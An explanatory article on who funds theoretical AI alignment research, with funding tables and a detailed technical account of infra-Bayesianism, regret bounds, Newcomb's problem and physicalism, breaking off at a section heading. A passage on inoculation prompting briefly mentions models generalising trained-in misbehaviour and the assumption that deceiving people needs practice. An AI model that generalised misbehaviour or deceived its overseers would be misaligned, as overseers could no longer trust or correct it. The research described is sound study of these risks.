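# Small funders and theoretical AI alignment research: who pays for infra-Bayesianism, natural abstractions and similar programmes

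## Alignment theory and the organisations that fund it

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Alignment theory is the mathematical and conceptual part of this research, and it mainly produces definitions, theorems and arguments rather than experiments on current models. Two of its programmes are infra-Bayesianism, an account of how an agent can learn and act when none of its hypotheses about the world is exactly true, and natural abstractions, the conjecture that very different minds will settle on much the same high-level concepts. Both relied mainly on grants from a few small philanthropic funders. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest funder of AI safety, rarely funded this kind of work directly.

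### The problem and its theoretical branch

In 1960, before AI alignment was a research field, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a machine a purpose must make certain it is the one they actually want. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the modern concern at least that far back. The definition of alignment remains unsettled. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes a common one, which says that an AI's goals, values and behaviour should all be consistent with what its creators or operators intend. But scientists mostly do not know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so in practice current research deals only with behaviour.

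Some of the disagreement is about substance, not just wording. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that people who use the term often differ about what they are trying to align. If the aim is a chatbot that reliably carries out its users' tasks, then training that chatbot further is alignment research. But according to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), the field grew out of theoretical concerns about hypothetical systems far more capable than any that existed, while most work today involves training existing models on human feedback, inspecting their internals, and evaluating them before and after release.

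*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) is an example of theoretical work. It adapts a question from statistical learning theory, which studies when a model that does well on its training examples will also do well on new ones. The paper replaces examples with requirements. A developer cannot express everything she wants in a single training objective, so she writes down many specific requirements, trains the system on some of them, and asks whether it will also meet requirements it has never encountered. The paper establishes how much independent evaluation is needed to get rigorous evidence that the system will meet them. It also gives a method for combining learned models so that, under explicit assumptions, the result satisfies the training requirements.

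A textbook bound (not theirs) illustrates this kind of result. Suppose a finished system would fail a fraction ε of all the requirements in some large pool. If an evaluator picks n requirements at random and independently of training, the chance that the system passes them all is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). So if the system passes 300 out of 300, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that it would fail no more than 1% of the pool. Proving this doesn't require running a model. The proof doesn't show whether the pool captures what the developer wanted, a question Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also leave open.

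Inoculation prompting is an example of experimental work. Researchers worry that a model that learns one mild form of misbehaviour in training will become more inclined to misbehave in general. They therefore ask for the mild misbehaviour openly in the training prompts, then check whether the trained model behaves better once the request is removed. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, lists the assumptions behind this style of work, including that language models might scale to human-level AI and that it is hard for a model to deceive people without prior practice. Researchers can test whether the technique works on an existing model, but it is harder to test whether those assumptions will hold for much more capable systems, and theorists see this as a large part of their job.

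Much of the theory that small funders supported belongs to agent foundations, the study of how idealised agents reason, decide and model a world that contains them. Altair, who runs the agent-foundations group Dovetail, commented under *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) that the group aimed to understand the nature of alignment problems through formalisation, so that other researchers could avoid them, postpone them or solve them more effectively. It was not trying to solve most of the standard problems itself. After a year, a funder of such work has little to check except the mathematics. Some projects also mix theorems with experiments, so deciding which ones count as theory takes judgement.

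### The funders

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In its renaming announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) dated its AI safety work to 2015 and put its giving with Tuna and Moskovitz at over $4 billion across all causes. It picks causes by their importance, tractability and how little funding they already receive. Within AI safety, it usually finds grantees through its own research rather than through applications. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and are likely to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling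 Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026), which identifies staff time as the main constraint on doing more.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications, has a changing group of evaluators assess them, and recommends grants for donors to make. An algorithm called the S-process divides the money based on the evaluators' judgements. The main donor has always been Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype. The first $2 million or so, in 2019, came from his donations through another non-profit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. According to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), Tallinn was the only donor in 2025, with twelve evaluators working for him. Moskovitz joined him as a donor in 2026.

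The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pooled donations and made small grants, many of them to individuals without an organisation. It started in 2017 at the Centre for Effective Altruism, when few others made grants in AI safety. EA Funds, which ran it, counts more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million over its lifetime and describes its niche as early-stage, small and speculative projects. Part-time managers chose the grants because, according to *Closing the LTFF*, the fund wanted the judgement of people who spent most of their week doing the kind of work it paid for. A former chair's retrospective, *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, reports 34 grants worth about $1.3 million in 2020, and 263 worth about $9.1 million between March 2022 and March 2023, an average of roughly $35,000 each. The LTFF closed in August 2026, and EA Funds opened a successor, the Transformative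 AI Fund.

Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, is closer to a marketplace. Researchers post proposals in public, anyone can donate to them, and a grant can go through in days. Part of the money passes through regrantors, who receive a budget from a donor or the platform and can recommend grants from it on their own. About two full-time staff run Manifund.

Lightspeed Grants ran a round in 2023 using the S-process. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, is a redesign of that method and is meant to take less of everyone's time. These two, SFF, the LTFF and Manifund are the small funders. Each moved far less money in a year than Open Philanthropy, at least until 2026.

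### The scale of the money

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), in its edition of 1 November, gives the totals and grant counts below. The averages are simple division.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Average grant in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | about $1.8M | $1B |
| SFF | $35M | 88 | about $0.4M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0 | – | $45M |
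| Manifund | $6M | 144 (projects) | about $40,000 | $8M |
| LTFF, then Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | 20 | about $60,000 | $4M |

Coefficient Giving gave almost ten times as much in 2025 as the small funders in the table combined. Its average grant would have covered about 40 average Manifund projects. This difference in grant size probably matters more than the difference in totals to a lone mathematician who needs a year's living costs.

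These totals cover all of AI safety, of which theory is a small part, and some rows include other causes too. SFF's figures are for entire rounds, and its 2026 recommendations include more than $1.3 million for a longevity foundation. Coefficient's $409 million combines its AI fund with another fund for global catastrophic risks in general. The LTFF gave less in 2025 than in the years when it mattered most to theorists. Manifund puts its giving at $5–6 million a year through 2024.

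The rows also repeat some of the same money. Manifund warns of this and thinks it makes little difference to the big picture, which is fair for the field as a whole, where one donor dominates. It makes more difference to the small funders, because they kept paying into each other:

- In 2021 Tallinn gave the LTFF $675,000 on SFF's recommendation, so the same dollars could appear once as SFF's giving and again as the LTFF's.
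- Open Philanthropy offered to match $3.5 million of donations to the LTFF, and donors had filled the match by 21 December 2023, according to an update from EA Funds (2023).
- SFF's total of $21.29 million for the second half of 2023 contains $9.62 million in grants that Lightspeed Grants organised, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* state.
- The LTFF put around $2 million of its remaining balance into the first round of Lightcone Commons.

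The largest and most recent overlap is in SFF's main 2026 round. Of the $63.13 million that SFF recommended, Moskovitz supplied $29.03 million and Tallinn $34.10 million. Dovetail's share was $1,000,000 from Moskovitz and $19,000 from Tallinn. Dovetail is an SFF grantee, but nearly all of this money came from the fortune behind Coefficient Giving, which did not make the grant itself.

### How the money reaches a researcher

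Theorists need little equipment, so funders mostly pay for their time. The simplest way to do this is a stipend, a grant that a named person lives on while doing research for a fixed period. The LTFF made many grants to individuals. These grants are small but can be difficult for a charity to administer, and *Closing the LTFF* lists them among the kinds that were legally complex for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

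An organisation can spend a general-support grant as it sees fit, whereas a restricted grant is tied to an agreed project. Nearly every entry in SFF's grant list is for general support. This suits theory fairly well, because a single failed proof may force mathematicians to change their research plan.

Many small research groups have no charitable status of their own, so they use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives the money for them and takes on the legal responsibility. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) needed such arrangements from the beginning. *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2019) explains that SFF could pay charities but not individuals, so an applicant had to belong to a charity, found one, or find one willing to act as sponsor. Sponsorship makes grants easy to misread. SFF's 2026 list shows $851,000 going to the Machine Intelligence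 Research Institute, a long-established alignment non-profit, but the institute has no entry of its own in that round, and all of the money is for two projects it sponsors, AI Impacts and the Eisenstat Research Program.

A matching pledge is a promise to add to whatever a grantee raises elsewhere, at an agreed rate and up to a ceiling. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* gives the example of an imaginary Beta Institute. The institute asks for an ordinary grant of $35,000, plus two dollars for every dollar it raises from others, up to $50,000 of donations, so the pledge can reach $100,000. If the S-Process recommends $100,000 in total, the institute gets $35,000 outright and a pledge of $65,000. It must raise $32,500 from others before its deadline to collect the full pledge. A published recommendation can therefore overstate what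 a grantee receives if it raises less than the pledge requires. Iliad, an organisation that supports foundational alignment research, received $20,000 outright and a pledge of $159,000 in the fund's 2026 round.

Donations that come directly or indirectly from a donor in the same round do not count towards a match. If that rule carried over to 2026, when Moskovitz was one of the donors, a grantee presumably could not use a Coefficient Giving grant to qualify for its matching pledge.

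### The question

In 2026 alignment theory began to receive much larger sums. Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that combines alignment theory with experiments. The grant consists of a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. It is more than four times what the LTFF gave away in its lifetime. The Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million, supports work in computational complexity theory and game theory, among other subjects. About £5.6 million of the fund comes from the AI company OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Infra-Bayesianism and natural abstractions developed before any of this, on stipends and modest general-support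 grants. Why did small funders support this work, and what does that show about the priorities of the largest funder?

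## The learning-theoretic agenda and infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is part of the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme that Vanessa Kosoy first set out in 2018. Kosoy had worked in software engineering for more than 15 years and was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute when Filan (2022) interviewed her for *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. She now works at the Technion in Haifa and at CORAL, a small research group.

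The agenda aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. With a strong enough theory, a researcher could prove, under stated assumptions, that a particular AI design pursues its user's goals. Kosoy (2023) compares such proofs to security proofs in cryptography in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. A security proof can't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password, but it reduces the question of whether a system is secure to whether the proof's assumptions hold. Kosoy shares other theorists' doubts about extrapolating from experiments alone.

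### Learning when some hypothesis is true

The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could produce its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, adjusts the weights as evidence arrives, and takes the actions with the highest expected utility. Most of Kosoy's research problems are shortcomings of AIXI. No computer can run it. It performs well on average across many hypothetical universes, but this guarantees little about its performance in the real one. Its goals can concern only what it directly observes. It also gives no good test for whether an existing system, such as a person, is an agent.

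A hypothesis, in the ordinary version of the theory, describes how the world responds to each action, with probabilities for whatever is random. The agent has a class of hypotheses, and its prior gives each one a weight before any evidence comes in. Regret is the reward that the agent loses because it had to learn. Over T rounds,

regret = T × V − (expected total reward),

where V is the expected reward per round for an agent that knew the true hypothesis from the start. A regret bound is a ceiling on this loss that holds whichever hypothesis in the class is true.

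The ceiling's growth rate matters most. If the ceiling grows in proportion to T, the agent may never improve. If it grows like √T, the agent loses at most about 100 units of reward over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and only 0.001 per round over a million rounds, so its behaviour approaches the best possible. Kosoy bases her definition of learning on this convergence, and says an agent has learned a fact when it behaves optimally given that fact.

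In some worlds, no agent can guarantee low regret. Suppose one of two buttons leads permanently to a good state and the other permanently to a bad one, and nothing indicates which is which. Kosoy calls such irreversible situations traps. Passwords cause a milder problem. Adding an n-bit password to a game makes its description only about n bits longer, but an agent needs on the order of 2ⁿ attempts to guess it, so simple worlds aren't always quick to learn. Kosoy thinks both problems come from how theorists define their guarantees. She is less sure about a third, which may be a fault in the agent itself.

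### When no hypothesis is true

Ordinary regret bounds assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. This assumption is reasonable for a board game, but Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that it is unreasonable for the physical world, which is far more complex than any agent inside it. An exact description of the world would be too large for the agent to use.

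The consequences can be bad even in a tiny example. Suppose a Bayesian agent has two hypotheses about a coin, that its chance of heads is 0.3 or that it is 0.7, and starts with even odds between them. The coin is actually fair, and 100 flips give 55 heads, an unremarkable result. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3 and each tail divides them by the same amount, so the ten extra heads leave the agent at about 4,800 to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis. More data doesn't fix this, because the odds keep swinging between the two hypotheses and are extreme most of the time.

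Other agents make realizability even harder to achieve. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob does the same to Alice, neither simulation ever finishes. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a more general version of the problem. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may not itself belong to H, so if one player learns successfully, the other may be facing an opponent outside its hypotheses. Theorists call this the grain of truth problem. One partial solution gives every agent access to the same "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Kosoy objects that this amounts to central coordination of the agents' designs.

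The usual remedy in learning theory is an agnostic guarantee. The theorist assumes nothing about the environment and promises only that the learner will do about as well as the best strategy in some fixed class. This approach is well developed for prediction. According to Kosoy and Pathak, it mostly fails for agents that act, because in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the agnostic version usually needs an infeasible amount of data. Infra-Bayesianism instead requires a hypothesis to specify less about the environment.

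### A set of probabilities instead of one

Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts under the name Diffractor, presented the theory in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Its simplest version replaces each probability distribution with a credal set, a closed and convex set of distributions. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two distributions in it. Philosophers and statisticians had used such sets for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a person's beliefs to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion.

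The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Without such probabilities it can't average over the set, so it values a plan by the worst expected reward that any member gives. For a credal set Ψ and a reward f,

E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f],

and the agent chooses the policy, or complete plan of action, for which this minimum is highest.

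Take a coin whose chance of heads lies anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. A winning bet pays 1 and a losing bet pays nothing.

| Option | Expected payoff if heads has chance 0.4 | Expected payoff if heads has chance 0.7 | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Bet on tails | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Take a sure payment | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Pick heads or tails at random, evenly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

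Checking the two end points is enough, because each payoff is linear between them. The random mix is best, and it wins with probability ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½ whatever the coin's chance p.

If the infra-Bayesian agent can't randomise, it takes the sure 0.45. A Bayesian never would, because it settles on a single value for the chance of heads, and then one of the two bets must be worth at least 0.5. The infra-Bayesian's caution leaves it worse off if the chance of heads really is 0.7, since betting on heads would have earned 0.7 on average.

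The value of the mix also depends on what the environment can react to. If an adversary could see which bet the agent had drawn before fixing the coin, it would set the probability of heads to 0.4 against a bet on heads and 0.7 against a bet on tails. The mix would then earn only 0.35 on average, and the sure payment would be better. A modeller has to decide whether the environment can react to the draw or only to the mix.

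### Updating on evidence

The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in it separately. Kyburg (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, describes this as the standard practice. If event E occurs, each distribution's probability p(A) becomes p(A and E)/p(E). But an agent that updates this way and chooses by the worst case can abandon its own best plan.

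An urn like Daniel Ellsberg's shows how. One third of the balls are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives 1. Otherwise, the agent bets on red or black and receives 1 if the bet is correct.

Before the draw, a plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow, so it guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning. A plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow, but it guarantees only 1/3 because there may be no yellow balls. The agent then hears that the ball is not yellow and applies Bayes' rule to each distribution. The guarantee for black falls to 0, because there may be no black balls, while the guarantee for red is still 1/3. The agent therefore switches to red, dropping the plan it had correctly judged best, even though it heard nothing surprising.

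The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by remembering what each distribution would have paid in the branch that didn't happen. Its basic object is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and b is an offset. The pair gives a reward f the value λE_μ[f] + b. In the notation of Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, if L equals 1 on the branch that the agent observed and 0 elsewhere, and g is the reward over whole histories, then the update is

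(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λE_μ[(1 − L)g]).

The agent then rescales the whole set so that a guaranteed reward of 0 still has value 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 still has value 1.

Suppose the share of black balls is β and the share of yellow is 2/3 − β. After the agent hears "not yellow", this distribution keeps weight 1/3 on red and β on black, and gains an offset of 2/3 − β, which is what the yellow branch would have paid. Betting on black is now worth β + (2/3 − β) = 2/3 for every β. Betting on red is worth 1 − β, which can be as low as 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan of betting on black.

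When the set contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Kosoy acknowledges that the rule is equivalent to one the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described. It achieves consistency by including the reward g in the update, but the agent's new beliefs then depend partly on what it wanted, so its beliefs and goals are no longer cleanly separate.

### Learning from partial descriptions

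An infra-Bayesian hypothesis assigns a credal set to each action, so it can be definite about part of the world and leave the rest open. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but the people around it are much harder to predict and may change their behaviour in response to what it did earlier. The robot can have a hypothesis that is precise about furniture and vague about people. This hypothesis must be true, which is a much weaker requirement than being an exact model of the house.

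Kosoy and Pathak study learning in a game called a robust bandit. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options, known as arms, whose payoffs it doesn't know. In the robust version, an adversary secretly picks the true hypothesis at the start. In each round the learner picks an arm, the adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that arm, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it and collects a reward. The learner's regret over T rounds is the gap between its total reward and T times the most that someone who knew the hypothesis, but not the adversary's choices, could guarantee per round.

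Several hypotheses can be true at once, which helps the learner. Suppose one hypothesis puts a coin's chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.7 and another puts it between 0.6 and 0.7. If the chance always stays between 0.6 and 0.7, both are true, and a learner with low regret against both must end up earning about 0.6 per round, rather than just the 0.4 guaranteed under the first hypothesis.

### The main theorems

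In her early result in this area, Kosoy constructed a forecaster that, under some technical conditions, almost surely comes to agree with any true partial hypothesis in a countable family. For instance, it could learn a rule that governs some parts of a sequence even if the rest follows no computable pattern. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) shows that a version of AIXI's prediction method, equipped with a reflective oracle, also converges for this kind of partial model, and bounds the expected total squared error in terms of a description of the rule.

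Kosoy's master's thesis under Shai Shalev-Shwartz, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), introduced the robust bandit framework for agents that act. She gave an algorithm for a large class of problems, loosely analogous to bandits in which the average reward is a linear function of the arm, and proved upper and lower bounds on regret. Kosoy and Pathak summarise the result as regret that grows like √T. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case and already force regret of that order, so no algorithm can improve on the rate.

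Appel and Kosoy then asked which classes of hypotheses are learnable. They adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had developed for ordinary hypotheses. It rests on the idea that a good learner should always be either earning high rewards or gaining information. The coefficient measures how badly a learner can do when the remaining hypotheses are nearly indistinguishable from its current beliefs. The robust version needs a one-way distance, because a vague hypothesis can cover a precise one but not the reverse. Their upper and lower bounds on regret don't match, but they are close enough to identify exactly which classes allow regret to grow as T raised to a power below one.

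The theory also improved on earlier regret bounds for specific problems, including robust reinforcement learning. For S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, the bound fell from about H²(SAT²)^(1/3) to about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. If constants are ignored too, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds S⁷A/H⁶. With 10-step episodes, that threshold is about 40 episodes for 10 states and 4 actions, and about a billion for 100 states and 10 actions.

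None of this work gave an algorithm that provably runs in reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak found one for a special case in which the arms and the outcomes each form a ball and a hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome. The learner keeps a region of average outcomes that it treats as possible. It picks the arm with the best worst case inside that region and plays it repeatedly. If the average outcome falls clearly outside the region, the learner enlarges the region and chooses again, which it needs to do only about log T times.

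This learner assumes the worst within its region, but the region starts out too small, so it overestimates the guarantees. It keeps trying arms that look good until the outcomes contradict its estimates. The first version of the algorithm checked for errors only after long fixed blocks of play and had regret of about T^(2/3). The improved version checks after every outcome, which reduces regret to about √T. The authors mostly proved the weaker bound themselves, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement, working from their notes. The British research agency ARIA and Coefficient Giving supported the work.

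Kosoy has also extended the approach to prediction with several acceptable answers. *Ambiguous Online Learning*, which appeared at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, studies a learner that can name more than one possible label at a time.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding a small sum. A predictor has already put a large sum in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes yields a little more than taking one, yet agents who take only the opaque box tend to end up with more money.

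Aryal and colleagues use payoffs of 1 and 10. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 1 + 10(1 − α), so one box is better whenever α is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, one box earns 9 on average and both boxes earn 2. Their program chose the better option at each accuracy they tried. Because they gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, this tested decision-making, not learning.

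An ordinary learning agent has difficulty here because it assumes that the world responds to its actions, but the contents of the box depend on its policy. In the infra-Bayesian version, an adversary makes the prediction. This alone is too pessimistic, because the adversary would always leave the box empty. The original theory therefore added a rule that any history in which a perfect predictor is wrong counts as infinitely rewarding. Since the adversary is trying to minimise the agent's reward, it never predicts wrongly. A policy of taking one box then guarantees 10 and a policy of taking both guarantees 1, so the agent takes one. Newer versions get the same effect by giving the impossible histories zero probability.

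A sceptic can fairly object that this rule simply assumes the answer, but the stronger argument for it comes from learning. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* considers agents that face such a problem repeatedly. Such an agent can include "the predictor is accurate" among its hypotheses and learn to act on it, as it would with any other regularity. Gelb works through several versions of Newcomb's problem and related puzzles, including some on which the two standard decision theories, causal and evidential, fail.

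Her main theorem there requires pseudocausality, which roughly means that the agent's reward must not depend on what it would do in a situation that has no chance of arising. Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes can violate this. Suppose the predictor fills the large box only for agents who would leave the small one behind after seeing the large one full. An agent who would take both never sees the large box full, so its reward depends on a choice it never gets to make. If the predictor sometimes errs, every situation has some chance of arising, and the problem meets the condition.

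### Physicalism and an alignment proposal

AIXI measures a theory's simplicity by how briefly it describes the agent's own inputs. Physicists instead look for simple laws about particles or fields, which would become far more complicated if rewritten as a description of the light falling on one person's retina. Kosoy says that AIXI has "cartesian privilege", because it treats its own viewpoint as special. This could be dangerous because such an agent might find it plausible that it lives in a simulation built around its inputs, and the simulators could then steer its behaviour.

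Infra-Bayesian physicalism gives the agent no privileged position. Its hypotheses are about which computations the universe is running, and the agent is one of those computations. The agent's goals also refer to computations, so it can care about things it never observes.

As a side effect, a physicalist agent can't place negative value on a computation taking place. Kosoy calls this the monotonicity principle. If a person's suffering is a computation, the agent can't count it as a harm in itself. In 2023 Kosoy called this a bizarre constraint and had only speculative explanations for it. In a later note beneath *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she wrote that she had a proposed solution and that monotonicity had been by far the framework's biggest problem.

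Physicalist Superimitation is the alignment proposal that she builds on this. The AI would work out what its user wants and pursue it more capably than the user could. For each hypothesis about the universe, it would:

1. find all the computations that count as agents;
2. pick out the user among them, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one;
3. infer the user's utility function.

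The AI would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility, using the inferred user's utility under each hypothesis. To find agents, Kosoy proposes a measure that is high when a simple goal explains a system's behaviour well. To find the user, she suggests starting the AI in a room with one person, so that each affects the other more directly than anyone else does. The AI would infer goals only from the user's past, so it would have no incentive to change the user into someone easier to satisfy.

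The safety of such an AI depends on the conjecture that two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly the same evidence, should reach similar conclusions. If that's true, the AI shouldn't end up with beliefs that its user would reject. The argument also seems to require that the user is a physicalist agent, and Kosoy leaves that question open.

People often tell Kosoy that humans don't have utility functions. She answers that asking whether an AI is aligned already assumes that people have more or less definite values. She adds that astronomers use the sun's centre of mass even though it isn't exactly defined either. This justifies using the approximation, but it doesn't show that an AI could infer a real person's utility function accurately enough from their behaviour. The proposal is still informal, and Kosoy says the case for the wider agenda doesn't depend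 on it.

### Objections

Aryal and colleagues tested whether an agent that always plans for the worst is too cautious to be useful. They used a game with two arms that give a reward with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. In risky worlds, the better arm also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. Their infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was better, but none to whether the world was risky.

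When 99% of worlds were risky and a Bayesian agent believed that only 1% were, its median regret was about 610, against 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian with an accurate prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian's caution put it at a disadvantage, with a median regret of 39.6 against 0.4 for a Bayesian with an accurate prior. The paper also reports that the infra-Bayesian agent's regret bounds remain linear in time, which does not count as learning by the agenda's own standard.

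In reply to the general objection, Appel and Kosoy argue that a learner with low regret against all its hypotheses does about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees, so it assumes the worst only about what that hypothesis leaves open. This works if the class contains a hypothesis that is both true and informative. In the experiment, the designers chose not to assign the risk a probability. Had they assigned one, the agent would have behaved like a Bayesian. So infra-Bayesianism still requires judgement, as choosing a Bayesian prior does, because someone has to decide what to leave out of the prior. Kosoy also conjectures that a few natural axioms single out the worst-case rule, which would make the rule look less arbitrary.

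Computational complexity is a more serious problem, and some of the best evidence for it comes from Kosoy's own work. She and Pathak show that small changes to their efficient case make learning NP-hard, so almost certainly no algorithm is fast on every instance. One such change is to let the outcomes fill a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball. In most of these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. They also found a case in which that step is easy but learning is still hard.

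Kosoy hopes that the real world has structure an agent can exploit, such as separate parts and processes on different timescales. She is looking for a "frugal compositional language", a way to describe complicated worlds that keeps good policies feasible to compute. In her later note, she reported interesting preliminary results but said the problem was still very much open. The working implementation by Aryal and colleagues handles only small sets of hypotheses, and only situations where the agent's actions don't change the state of the world.

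The theory is still far from describing modern AI systems, which are neural networks that nobody designed as ideal agents. A trained network may resemble an ideal agent so loosely that theorems about ideal agents barely apply to it. Kosoy thinks it plausible that deep learning algorithms already approximate the kind of learner she is trying to define. If so, a good theory of deep learning would be another way to reach her goal. She gives that work lower priority because many academics already do it and because breakthroughs could speed up dangerous AI. Under her own plan, engineers might implement an algorithm with proven guarantees, or build something only loosely based on it and argue that the differences don't matter.

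In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but much less sure that the solution would arrive in time. Most of the work was still ahead, and she said that there were more open problems ready to work on than competent researchers to work on them. Reviewers of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* disagreed about how automated research would affect the agenda's prospects. One thought that this kind of theory was overrated compared with approaches that rely on AI systems to do the research. Another asked what the automated researchers would work on, and suggested Kosoy's list of problems. The √T theorem is a small example in the second reviewer's favour, because Kosoy and Pathak chose the problem and proved a weaker bound, and an AI model then proved the stronger one.

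## How the learning-theoretic agenda was funded

Most of the funding for the learning-theoretic agenda paid a few people's salaries. The published grants that were probably meant for it total about $1 million from 2020 to 2025. A little under half of this came from the British agency ARIA, and the rest came from the LTFF, Lightspeed Grants and SFF. The true total is higher because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a donor lottery also paid for the work, though the amounts are unclear.

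### Grants to Kosoy herself

Kosoy did much of her work as an independent researcher. Petillo introduces her that way in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* and names MIRI and the LTFF as her supporters. Kosoy writes in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, her funding proposal on Manifund, that both paid her personally rather than through her research group.

In November 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000, with no stated term, to create a mathematical theory of artificial general intelligence and its alignment. This was the largest of the ten grants in the fund's regular round and made up 28% of the money. In the fund's *November 2020* (2020), Oliver Habryka wrote that he hadn't had the chance to understand the agenda fully and had relied mainly on references. These came from researchers at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and from a few independent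 researchers. They didn't all think hers was the most promising direction in the field, but almost all thought it was worth pursuing and that she should be funded to do so.

Habryka was more excited about this grant than about any other in the round. He had struggled to find people he wanted to fund in technical alignment research, and he thought Kosoy was working on the core problems. He also knew some of her earlier research and valued her detailed criticism of other people's work. The LTFF was therefore backing a person whom other specialists trusted, and the manager who wrote up the grant did not check the mathematics closely. That's a reasonable way to fund work that few people can assess, but it depends on the referees being independent. Kosoy was a research associate at MIRI by 2022, so some of her referees may have been colleagues.

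The LTFF reportedly gave Kosoy another $100,000 in January 2023, as two years' salary. That grant is unconfirmed, so the total below excludes it. Still, the LTFF very probably did fund her again at some point after its earlier $100,000 grant. In her Manifund bid, Kosoy lists the LTFF among the funders of a year's work that ARIA also helped pay for, and ARIA didn't award its grant until September 2024, almost four years after that earlier LTFF grant.

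The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that also makes grants, paid Lukas Holter Melgaard £9,600 for a three-month project summarising infra-Bayesianism.

### ALTER and the American project

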